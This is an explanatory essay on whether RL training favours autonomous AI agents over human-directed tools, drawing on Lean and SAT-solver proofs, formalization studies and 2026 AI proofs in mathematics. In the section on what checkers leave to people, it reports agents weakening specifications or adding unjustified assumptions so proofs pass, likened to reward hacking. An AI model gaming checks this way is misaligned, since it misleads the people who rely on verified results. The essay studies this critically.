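| **Easy to check** | BFS-Prover-V2 suggesting a proof step; GraphCast forecasting the weather for an emergency planner | Seed-Prover 1.5 proving a theorem; Devin fixing a software bug that existing tests can detect |
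| **Hard to check** | Microsoft Copilot helping to draft a strategy memo; ChatGPT discussing a career change | Google's Deep Research writing a report on an open policy question; OpenAI's Operator planning a trip in a web browser |

GraphCast is a model from Google DeepMind that forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead. It is a judgment-support tool when a planner uses it to decide whether to evacuate a town. Anyone can score its forecasts against the weather that follows. If the fourth premise of the original argument, that judgment support is hard to score, is meant to cover every case, GraphCast is a counterexample.

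But GraphCast learned from historical weather records, without RL, so it doesn't show that RL is a good way to train such tools. Scoring the forecast also checks only part of the planner's decision. Even with a perfect forecast, the planner has to weigh the danger of staying against the cost and risk of moving thousands of people.

The top right and bottom left cells fit the original argument. The objection depends on the other two, which are exceptions. Companies already sell autonomous agents for hard-to-check work, so selling one clearly doesn't require a reliable checker. But these sales don't show how good the agents' work is compared with that of a tool under human direction.

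### Does RL train agents?

The original argument may be appealing partly because of the word "agent", which RL researchers customarily use for any system they train, whatever it does. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects to this habit. The term was in use by 1995, well before modern deep learning, so it can't be based on evidence about what RL does to large neural networks. Turner prefers the neutral term "policy", which leaves researchers to investigate whether a particular policy plans and pursues goals.

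Eric Drexler made a similar point earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute. He distinguished the training system from what it produces, and noted that the product need not be an agent. For example, researchers had used RL to train the part of an image-recognition network that selects which regions of an image to process, and to design the structure of other neural networks.

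Turner doesn't conclude that RL has no effect on agency. He considers several reasons to think that it might produce agents:

- Developers often use RL for tasks that involve acting, such as games and robotics.
- RL can reinforce behavior that people couldn't demonstrate themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip.
- In many RL methods, what a policy does now affects the data it learns from next.

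He finds none of these very strong, but he leans toward the view that RL combines abilities from earlier training and directs them toward goals.

Turner calls a system "agentic" if it plans internally to achieve a goal. Such planning is different from autonomy. A chess program might search millions of positions to advise a player on one move, and the player can still ignore the advice. Even if RL makes models better at planning, people can decide how much of a plan to let them carry out.

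The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers another reason to separate capability from agency in his 2023 post *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*. He compares language models to a forklift, which can lift more than a champion weightlifter but whose driver decides what to lift. He argues that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict the next word in existing text, which doesn't involve pursuing goals in the world. Developers can then adapt the model into a chatbot or an agent. In a reply under the post, he estimated that learning to predict text accounted for 99.9% of the computation used to train models like GPT-3.5. He did not deny that people would build useful agents, but expected most of their intelligence to come from the underlying predictive model.

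Barak's estimate no longer describes how companies train their leading models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a major shift from scaling up next-word prediction to adding large amounts of RL. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from RL and other training after the prediction stage. The base model could still account for most of these systems' knowledge, but RL accounted for much of their improvement, and the original argument is about improvement.

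Branwen challenges Barak's other claim, that predictive models lack agency. The models learn to predict text written by people, who make plans and pursue goals, and Branwen regards this as a form of learning to imitate agents. He points out that language models produce plans without being asked to and can help control robots without further training. Within a few weeks of OpenAI offering access to its model in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run on its own. A critic replied that the models have no apparent drive to change the world, and only respond to a prompt and then stop.

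If Branwen is right, it is harder to treat a predictive model as just a tool, like a forklift. But his reply gives little support to the claim that *RL* favors agents, because it implies that much of the agency was there before RL began. He and the critic are also partly addressing different questions, since Branwen is describing what a model can do when someone connects it to tools, while the critic is asking whether it would start anything by itself. Answering these questions wouldn't tell us how often people will choose to let such a model work alone.

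### A necessary link and a tendency

A reply to Barak's post distinguishes logical from statistical independence, and the distinction also applies to checkability and autonomy. Two properties are logically independent if a thing can have either one without the other. They are statistically independent if having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. Height and weight are logically independent, since some tall people are light and some short people are heavy, but they aren't statistically independent, because tall people tend to weigh more.

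If 80% of AI products for checkable tasks and 20% of other AI products were autonomous, and the rest were human-directed, every cell of the table would still be occupied. The examples in the table refute the claim that checkable tasks *must* go to autonomous agents. The original argument needs only the weaker claim that they usually do, which the examples don't refute.

Some evidence does suggest that agents are used more for work that is easy to check. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering, which is unusually easy to check, accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports that customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each account for only a few percent.

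These figures are from one company whose products are popular with programmers. They also lack a necessary comparison with software engineering's share of all AI use, including use that people closely direct. If that share were half, software engineering's share of agent use would not be evidence of a link between checkability and autonomy. Even if there is a link, the high commercial value of code could explain it.

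Theorem proving is a cleaner comparison because the checker stays the same. *Seed-Prover 1.5* argues that agents are better provers than systems that either check every step with Lean or submit one complete proof. The agent alone solved 359 of 660 past Putnam problems, compared with 331 for ByteDance's previous system, which used a lot of computation per problem. The new agent had also received more training, so autonomy alone doesn't explain the difference. The benchmark also counts only theorems that software proves by itself, so it doesn't measure how much a tool helps a mathematician.

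Three questions would help decide whether RL favors agents. One is whether people keep directing AI in fields where results are easy to check. If they do so only while the systems are weak, and hand over the work once the systems improve, that would support the original argument. If they still choose the problems and guide the work when capable agents are available, that would support the objection. Coding is an obvious place to look. Anthropic studied about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. People are evidently still involved, but hours of use don't measure how much they decide.

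A fair test of whether agents do worse than human-directed tools when results are hard to check would use the same model in both roles. If an agent writes worse policy reports than code, policy reports may just be harder for AI in general. The original argument gains support if removing the person harms the report more than the code, because the value of human direction would then depend on checkability.

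It also matters whether RL can train helpers as easily as agents. The reward $r(x, y)$ leaves out the user, so the same checker can train all three theorem-proving products. But this also means that it doesn't reward a system for helping a person. That would require a reward such as $u(x, y, d)$, where $d$ is what the person decides or does after seeing $y$.

Getting $d$ from real people would take too much of their time. If each of the roughly 5.3 million rollouts that trained DeepSeek's experimental model had needed ten minutes of someone's time, the training would have taken nearly 890,000 hours, or more than 440 years of full-time work. Developers can avoid this by simulating the person, or by scoring the advice without reference to anyone who might use it, as Xin and colleagues did with proof steps. Whether RL favors agents then depends partly on how well systems trained with these substitutes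 help real people.

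## How people direct proof assistants and solvers

Proof assistants and solvers are the main evidence for the objection. Both produce results that a program can check, and people directed both long before language models existed. A person using a proof assistant can choose every step of a proof, while a person using a solver writes out the problem and leaves the whole search to the program.

### A short proof in Lean

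To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first has to state exactly what that means. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the person can state the theorem as "if $m = 2a$ for some $a$ and $n = 2b$ for some $b$, then $m + n = 2c$ for some $c$." In the code below, the first three lines state the theorem and the last four prove it. The symbol ∃ means "there is", and `hm` and `hn` are names for the two assumptions.

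```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exists a + b
  omega
```

Each line of the proof is a tactic, a command that simplifies or finishes the current goal. The editor shows the known facts and the open goal after every tactic:

| After this line | Known facts | Open goal |
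|---|---|---|
| The statement | $m$ and $n$ are each twice some number | Find a $c$ with $m + n = 2c$ |
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | $m = 2a$, and $n$ is twice some number | Find a $c$ with $m + n = 2c$ |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | $m = 2a$ and $n = 2b$ | Find a $c$ with $m + n = 2c$ |
| `exists a + b` | $m = 2a$ and $n = 2b$ | Show that $m + n = 2(a + b)$ |
| `omega` | | None |

The only idea in this proof is to choose $a + b$ for $c$, and the person supplies it. If they had typed `a * b` instead, the goal would have become $m + n = 2ab$, which is usually false, and the next line would have failed. The last tactic, `omega`, is an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic. The person could have done this step by hand, substituting $2a$ and $2b$ and factoring out the 2.

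People who use Lean don't have to trust its tactics. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that Lean translates the finished proof into a much simpler language, and that a small program called the kernel then checks every deduction in it. If a faulty tactic produces a wrong deduction, the kernel rejects it. The check is therefore the same whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the tactics.

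People can also choose how closely to direct the work. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares tactics to moves in a game. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, he writes that a powerful tactic does in one move what would otherwise take hundreds, and that the best ones also let the user go through the same work step by step. In a long proof, people usually split the theorem into lemmas and type `sorry` where a proof is still missing. Lean provisionally accepts the gap, so people can see whether the overall plan works before they fill in the details.

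### A search with a solver

The user of a solver does more work at the start and much less afterwards. One example is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether it is possible to divide all the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple.

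Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used a SAT solver, which works out whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses. They gave each number $i$ a variable $x_i$, which is true if the number is in group A and false if it is in group B. For 3, 4 and 5 they wrote two clauses:

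$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \;\land\; (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_5)$$

The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not". The left clause requires at least one of the numbers to be in group A, and the right clause requires at least one to be in group B, so the three can't all be in the same group. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, which gives 18,944 clauses.

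The solver found a way to divide the numbers from 1 to 7,824 and showed that no way exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, so nobody can divide all the whole numbers either.

A computer can check the division of the first 7,824 numbers in about a second by going through the triples. The impossibility result is harder to check because it covers $2^{7825}$ possible divisions, so the solver also has to produce a proof, which is a list of additional clauses. For example, if a problem contains the clauses $x \lor y$ and $\lnot x \lor y$, then $y$ has to be true whatever $x$ is, so the proof can add $y$ as a clause. A separate checker confirms that no added clause makes a solvable problem unsolvable. If the list ends in a clause that nothing can satisfy, the original problem has no solution.

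The full proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and his co-authors published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it. The search took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processors, and the check took another 16,000 hours. The check is very reliable, but it takes far longer than the few seconds that Wei's conditions for a good training task allow.

The researchers wrote the program that produces the clauses and kept it to 19 lines so that others could check it by hand. They noticed that swapping the two groups changes nothing, so they could put the number 2,520, which occurs in the most triples, in one group without losing any solutions. Heule adjusted the rules for dividing the search into smaller problems, which cut the expected computing time from about 300,000 hours to 35,000.

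After that, the solver worked through a million subproblems without anyone approving a step. It still counts as a human-directed tool, but this kind of direction allows a great deal of unsupervised work. A defender of the original argument could fairly say that the example shows people doing little more than choosing the problem.

Some solvers run without a person asking each question. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a blog post from Galois, a company that specializes in verifying software, mentions that Amazon's cloud service runs solvers about a billion times a day to help control access to stored data.

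The Pythagorean proof also explains very little. Heule and colleagues call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They found a partial explanation by comparing the solutions for 7,824. Once 2,520 is assigned to a group, every solution puts 5,180 and 5,865 together in one group, and 625 and 7,800 together in the other. The number 7,825 forms a triple with each of these pairs, so it can't go in either group. Only the computation shows why those four numbers always end up where they do.

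### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project combined proof assistants and solvers with the work of more than fifty people. The mathematician Terence Tao launched it in September 2024 to try a new way of doing research with machine assistance.

The project studied operations that combine two things into one, as addition does. A law is an equation that holds whatever the things are, such as the commutative law, $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$, where $\diamond$ stands for the operation. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for every ordered pair, whether every operation that obeys the first law must also obey the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, questions.

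One counterexample is enough to show that the answer to such a question is no. For example, rock-paper-scissors defines an operation where $x \diamond y$ is the winner of $x$ against $y$, and $x \diamond x = x$. The order of the players doesn't matter, so the operation is commutative. But (rock $\diamond$ paper) $\diamond$ scissors is scissors, while rock $\diamond$ (paper $\diamond$ scissors) is rock. So the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, $(x \diamond y) \diamond z = x \diamond (y \diamond z)$.

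About 37% of the implications were true and 63% false. Computers settled most of them. A search through every operation on at most four things took 165 hours of processor time and produced 524 examples, which together disproved 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs of formal statements, were very effective on the true implications. The project needed direct proofs of only 10,657 of these. The other true ones follow from them, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third.

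People worked mostly on the remaining cases and on the methods. They suggested types of operation that might provide counterexamples, decided where to use the automated provers, and rewrote some of the computer's proofs so that people could read them. About two dozen false implications needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months to settle and formalize in Lean, and several contributors wrote the final proof, which was more than 4,000 lines long.

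Lean let people who barely knew each other combine their work. Many of the informal proofs contained serious errors, and nobody could have reviewed everything by hand, so contributors submitted their proofs in Lean and the project accepted only proofs that passed automatic checks. Organizers still set the tasks, reviewed the definitions and helped people who got stuck. Language models played a small part: they helped write code for the project's visual tools, completed lines of Lean, and in one case guessed a set of rules that settled all the questions about one law. On the hardest implications, Bolan and colleagues found that the models suggested nothing useful that people hadn't already thought of. This finding is out of date because the models were the public ones of 2024 and early 2025.

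The project is good evidence that people can stay in charge of a large and almost completely checkable piece of research. However, its organizers had chosen the topic because it suited this way of working, and progress was unusually easy to measure. Bolan and colleagues also say that using automated provers early on may have settled some questions before anyone could find a more interesting proof that a person could follow, and no checker would have detected that loss.

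### What people give to AI and what they keep

Language models have since become much more useful in proof assistants, above all for formalization, which means translating a statement and its proof from ordinary mathematical writing into a language like Lean. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) used a survey and a small trial to study how people divide this work with AI.

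The survey ran in October and November 2025 and had 31 usable responses. Twenty-seven people gave informative answers about how they would like to work in future. Nineteen of them wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs. A third of the people who mentioned AI for formalization wanted it to do everything. Eighteen of the 27 wanted to keep creative or strategic control while using AI, and another four didn't want to use it at all.

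In the trial, held between May and August 2025, seven people who knew at least some Lean received six problems with written proofs. Over two weeks, they formalized three problems without AI and three with any AI tools they liked, in random order. One problem, counting the ways to cover a small board with dominoes, was mathematically simple but awkward to state in Lean.

Access to AI raised the chance of a correct formalization by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. The study didn't show whether AI saved time. The estimated time was about 7 minutes longer with AI, but the interval ran from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer.

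The recordings suggest how people used the tools:

- Five participants did most of the formalization themselves, and used AI to complete lines or find existing lemmas.
- One pasted whole problems into chatbots and copied error messages back to them. This participant had little experience and solved only one of the three problems for which AI was allowed, in about three times the average time.
- One used nine different tools over the course of the study. On one problem, this person accepted a large block of AI-written code, deleted it, and wrote a simpler proof mostly alone.

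When asked about future tools, one participant wanted AI to handle the tedious details and added, "I'm happy to do the main structure." Another disliked having AI write too much code because it became hard to keep track of how the program worked.

These results fit the objection, since people in a highly checkable field wanted AI to help them without taking over. But the samples were small, and the survey respondents volunteered after seeing the survey on social media or mailing lists. Many complained that the tools were unreliable. Someone who keeps control because the AI makes mistakes may give up that control when the AI improves, and the study ended before most people had tried capable coding agents.

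In a 2025 account from Galois, an expert describes wanting to formalize an old research paper of his on programs that run several processes at once. He had already found that AI models built to prove individual theorems didn't help much, because proving theorems is only part of the job. Formalizing a theory also means choosing the concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into smaller ones, and working out why something has failed. Often the trouble comes from an earlier decision, such as a poor choice of definition, and fixing it means changing much of the project.

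He therefore used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and wrote almost no Lean himself. The agent drew up a plan, and he acted as its "project manager", telling it to start each stage and correcting it when it went wrong. It got about halfway through the plan and produced some 2,500 lines of Lean. It sometimes completed a large task at the first attempt, but more often it needed a few corrections, and fairly often it kept repeating a failing approach. The rare conceptual mistakes caused the most trouble, because Lean didn't report them as errors and the agent wrote its misunderstanding into comments that it later relied on. He believed the work took longer than it would have by hand, although he didn't formalize the paper again to compare.

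*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an agent that worked out definitions, theorems and proof sketches detailed enough for AI to turn into checked proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant. This cost $70 and took two hours of computing and one day of human review, compared with about five days for a person to write a similar document. Other AI systems now find proofs of major open problems with little human direction. However, some of the Isabelle agent's definitions and assumptions were missing or slightly wrong. Reading its document critically helped the user understand the problem and learn the correct specification.

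Agents also choose different work than people do. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) examined more than 6,000 points in the histories of nine Lean projects. At each point, they gave an AI agent the project as it stood, asked it to take the next step, and compared its changes with what people had done. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

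The agents mostly filled gaps and left the rest alone. Between 59% and 92% of the existing definitions and theorems they changed contained a `sorry`, the marker for a missing proof, compared with 19% of those that people changed. People worked more on intermediate lemmas, where the main ideas of an argument tend to be, and were far more willing to delete things.

But a gap can be deliberate. A mathematician may leave a `sorry` because the statement is likely to change, or because the proof depends on a result that isn't available yet. When an agent chose to fill a gap, people later changed the statement itself in 25% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, so the agent's proof would have been premature.

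Gyevnár and DeDeo gave the agents deliberately vague instructions, and an agent that knew the project's plans might have chosen better. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, their result suggests a division of labor that both sides of the argument could cite. People kept the planning, as the objection would predict. The agents worked where Lean could check whether they had finished, as one would expect if training on checkable tasks had shaped their habits. The study didn't look at training, so it can't show that this was the cause.

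### What the checker leaves to people

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check that the statement says what the person meant. Bolan and colleagues write that only human review can catch a mistake in the statement, and de Moura calls this reading of statements the "human contract" that automation can't eliminate.

One of the participants in the study by Collins and colleagues made such a mistake. The task was to find all solutions of

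$$12x \equiv 9 \pmod{15}$$

which means all whole numbers $x$ for which $12x$ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The solutions are 2, 7, 12 and so on, or $x = 5n + 2$ for any whole number $n$. The participant stated and proved that if $x$ is a solution, then $x$ has this form. Lean accepted the proof, and the theorem is true. But it doesn't say that every number of this form is a solution. A theorem of the same type could have listed $5n + 3$ as well, or simply said that every solution is a whole number, and Lean would have accepted that too. The graders marked the answer wrong because a complete statement needs both directions.

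In software, the same problem can hide in a perfectly standard definition of correctness. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) uses one that says, in simplified notation:

$$\varphi(s) \;\text{ and }\; P \text{ goes from } s \text{ to } t \text{ and stops} \;\Longrightarrow\; \psi(s, t)$$

Here $P$ is the program, which starts in state $s$ and ends in state $t$. The condition $\varphi$ describes the permitted inputs, and $\psi$ describes a correct result. In the earlier task of finding the second-largest number in a list, if $\varphi$ permits only lists without repeated numbers, a proof does not cover the list 7, 7, 2. A program that runs forever also satisfies the definition for every input, because it never stops in a wrong state. Ruling that out requires a separate proof that the program finishes.

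An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can easily succeed by weakening the specification. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that agents in its case studies tended to reduce what they had to prove, or to add unjustified assumptions, if that got the proof through the checker. The paper attributes this to developers optimizing agents for proofs that pass. The behavior looks like reward hacking, although case studies of finished agents can't establish that training caused it. The paper recommends that experts take responsibility for the formal statements and major design decisions, and leave local proof work to the agents.

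Even when the theorem is right, a checked proof may not confirm the argument that someone wrote down. In a simple example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot for a Lean version of a written proof that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The theorem is true, but the written proof relied on the factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it gives −1 at $x = 0$, where $p$ is 1. The chatbot used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that the check had succeeded might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

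Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper, for example, requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean version requires five. This casts no doubt on the theorem, which Lean has checked, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But because the two versions differ, mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it themselves. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a program can solve. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't indicate how often a good system would misread an ordinary theorem.

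The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no gaps, and Lean accepted it, but it relied on a bug in the kernel. The bug made it possible to prove any statement, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving a short demonstration of the bug, according to their account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

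One precaution is to run the same proof through a second, independently written checker. The Equational Theories Project did this with the checker that *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes. Developing that checker had uncovered a kernel bug. Two checkers can still share a weakness. Other Lean release notes describe a false proof that both the kernel and an independent checker, nanoda, accepted. Such bugs are rare, and developers can fix them for everyone at once. A badly stated theorem is a more common danger because it can occur in any project, and even a fully reliable kernel wouldn't detect it.

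Developers are trying to automate part of the work of checking statements. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the statement, tests it with Lean, and revises it until it also passes a review of its meaning. The statement then stays fixed, so the separate agent that writes the proof can't make its own task easier by changing it. *Intent Formalization* (2026), an article about software, takes the view that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. It proposes making that judgment easier, for instance by showing the user test cases that reveal what a specification would allow.

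If this works, people will have less to do. A person who writes a statement, plans its proof and chooses the lemmas is directing the work closely. Reading a finished statement and accepting any proof that passes the kernel's check is closer to level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, where the user is only an approver. Someone has to say what a theorem should mean, which is a good reason to expect people to stay involved in formal mathematics, but they may not direct much of the work.

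## Autonomous AI in mathematics and what is left for people to decide

In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This makes mathematics a good test of whether people keep directing AI in a checkable field once capable agents are available. A proof found by AI doesn't by itself show how closely people directed the work. Two efforts on the equations of fluid flow are especially informative because they tackled closely related problems in quite different ways.

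### Two efforts on the fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (internal friction) and $f$ is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid keeps its volume as it moves. Setting $\nu$ to zero gives the simpler Euler equations.

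Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. For the Navier–Stokes equations, this is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that a fluid under a smooth force can break down.

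Blowup is easy to produce if the force can be anything. One can write down a motion whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and solve for $f$, but $f$ will usually become infinite too. The solution in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest. Several terms in the equation grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The result proves versions C and D.

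Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They used various AI models, including OpenAI's. Both efforts relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

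Tao (2026) outlined the Madrid approach in a post about Buckmaster and Alpöge's result. The approach starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the approach adds the next one. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used an infinite cascade of such ripples to make the Euler equations blow up. Their combined force was too rough to meet the conditions of the prize problem, so the remaining step was to keep it smooth.

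In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge removed the force, as Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked on the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu. For Navier–Stokes, they used a different approach, which Tao calls one of the expected ones. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists near it.

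| Announced in 2026 | By | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Euler | Smooth |
| September 8 | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| September 8 | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| November 20 | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| November 20 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

Blowup with no outside force is the stronger conclusion, because the fluid has to do everything itself.

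### How much people directed the work

Quanta described OpenAI's agents as autonomous and, in the same sentence, as working under the direction of the company's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit.

The effort began on September 1, after OpenAI's staff heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had a new internal model whose mathematical ability had impressed them, so they set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The groups working on Navier–Stokes received different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite.

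Staff also assigned some easier problems, including the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and had received this kind of guidance. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

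The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, so nobody could have directed the mathematics closely. Reading them all at one message a second, without a break, would have taken a person 31 days.

By OpenAI's account, people mostly decided where the effort should go. Some of those decisions took little judgment. Covering all four versions of the problem doesn't require a view about which is true, and an AI tool combined the groups' insights. Concentrating on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result took more judgment, but a simple rule, such as moving agents to the problem most similar to one they have just solved, would have led to the same choice. The run had more human direction than the phrase "10,000 autonomous agents" suggests, though OpenAI could probably automate much of it.

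The dispute over credit is partly about the same question. Few people had been working with smooth forcing, so Buckmaster became suspicious when he learned that OpenAI had used it soon after rumors of his progress began to spread. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he had also put drafts of his work into Codex. By Buckmaster's account, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, first told Alpöge that the run had involved very little human input, and it later emerged that a whole team had worked on it. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

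OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they released it. According to Live Science, Bubeck also told Wired that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. In its announcement, OpenAI conceded that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Buckmaster says that he is not accusing anyone and that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data. He has called for an independent investigation.

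If the agents learned the Madrid approach from the literature, or even from someone's drafts, the people who developed it should get part of the credit, but the run would be no less autonomous. A student who reads a published paper and then solves a problem without help has still worked alone. The prompts that staff wrote during the run are better evidence of how autonomous it was, and OpenAI says it offered to show all of them to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

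Buckmaster and Alpöge kept more control. They chose to extend the Madrid approach and spent most of a year making slow progress. In mid-August they obtained the forced Euler result, and by August 22 they had a proof verified in Lean. Even so, AI did much of the proving. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and the two spent the following weeks trying to make it presentable. They released it earlier than planned because of the rumors, and Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the writing.

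The unforced Euler problem is the only one in the table that both sides solved. The loosely directed agents solved it about eleven weeks before the mathematicians, after roughly two days of work. This favors the view that people can leave the search to agents, but the comparison isn't fair. The two sides used different models and amounts of computing power, they started at different times, and the mathematicians could read OpenAI's result before they finished their own. The mathematicians also wanted more than a valid proof. Tao describes their Euler paper as human-readable and ranks it as the best digested of November's results.

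### A proof on the third day

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers. Its proof gives a clearer view of what people do after a machine has finished.

Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of 0s and 1s. It costs something to read the string, so the aim is to read it as few times as possible. If a quantum computer reads the string $T$ times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial $f$ in the bits, with degree $d$ of at most $2T$ and values between 0 and 1. An ordinary computer can imitate it by estimating that polynomial. To do this cheaply, it needs to know which bits matter most. The influence of bit $i$ is the average squared change in $f$ when that bit flips:

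$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\left(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\right)^2\right]$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the variance of $f$, however long the string is.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates this with a polynomial on four bits:

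$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping bit 4 always changes $f$ by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of bit 3 is 0.01, and the influence of bits 1 and 2 is 0.02 each. The ordinary computer should therefore read bit 4 first. If it is 1, $f$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and if it is 0, $f$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Continuing to read the most influential bit that remains soon gives a good estimate, provided there is always an influential bit to read. The theorem guarantees this, so on most random strings a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

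The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day, the system produced a complete proof, which passed verification in Lean. Staff then set the system on related open problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

It is unclear how much of this to attribute to the research system, and therefore to the people who designed it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know how much the system contributed compared with the model. He also hadn't yet understood the proof, but he believed it because there was a Lean certificate and other experts had worked through the argument. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case of the conjecture in August, wrote an exposition for people who want to learn the ideas.

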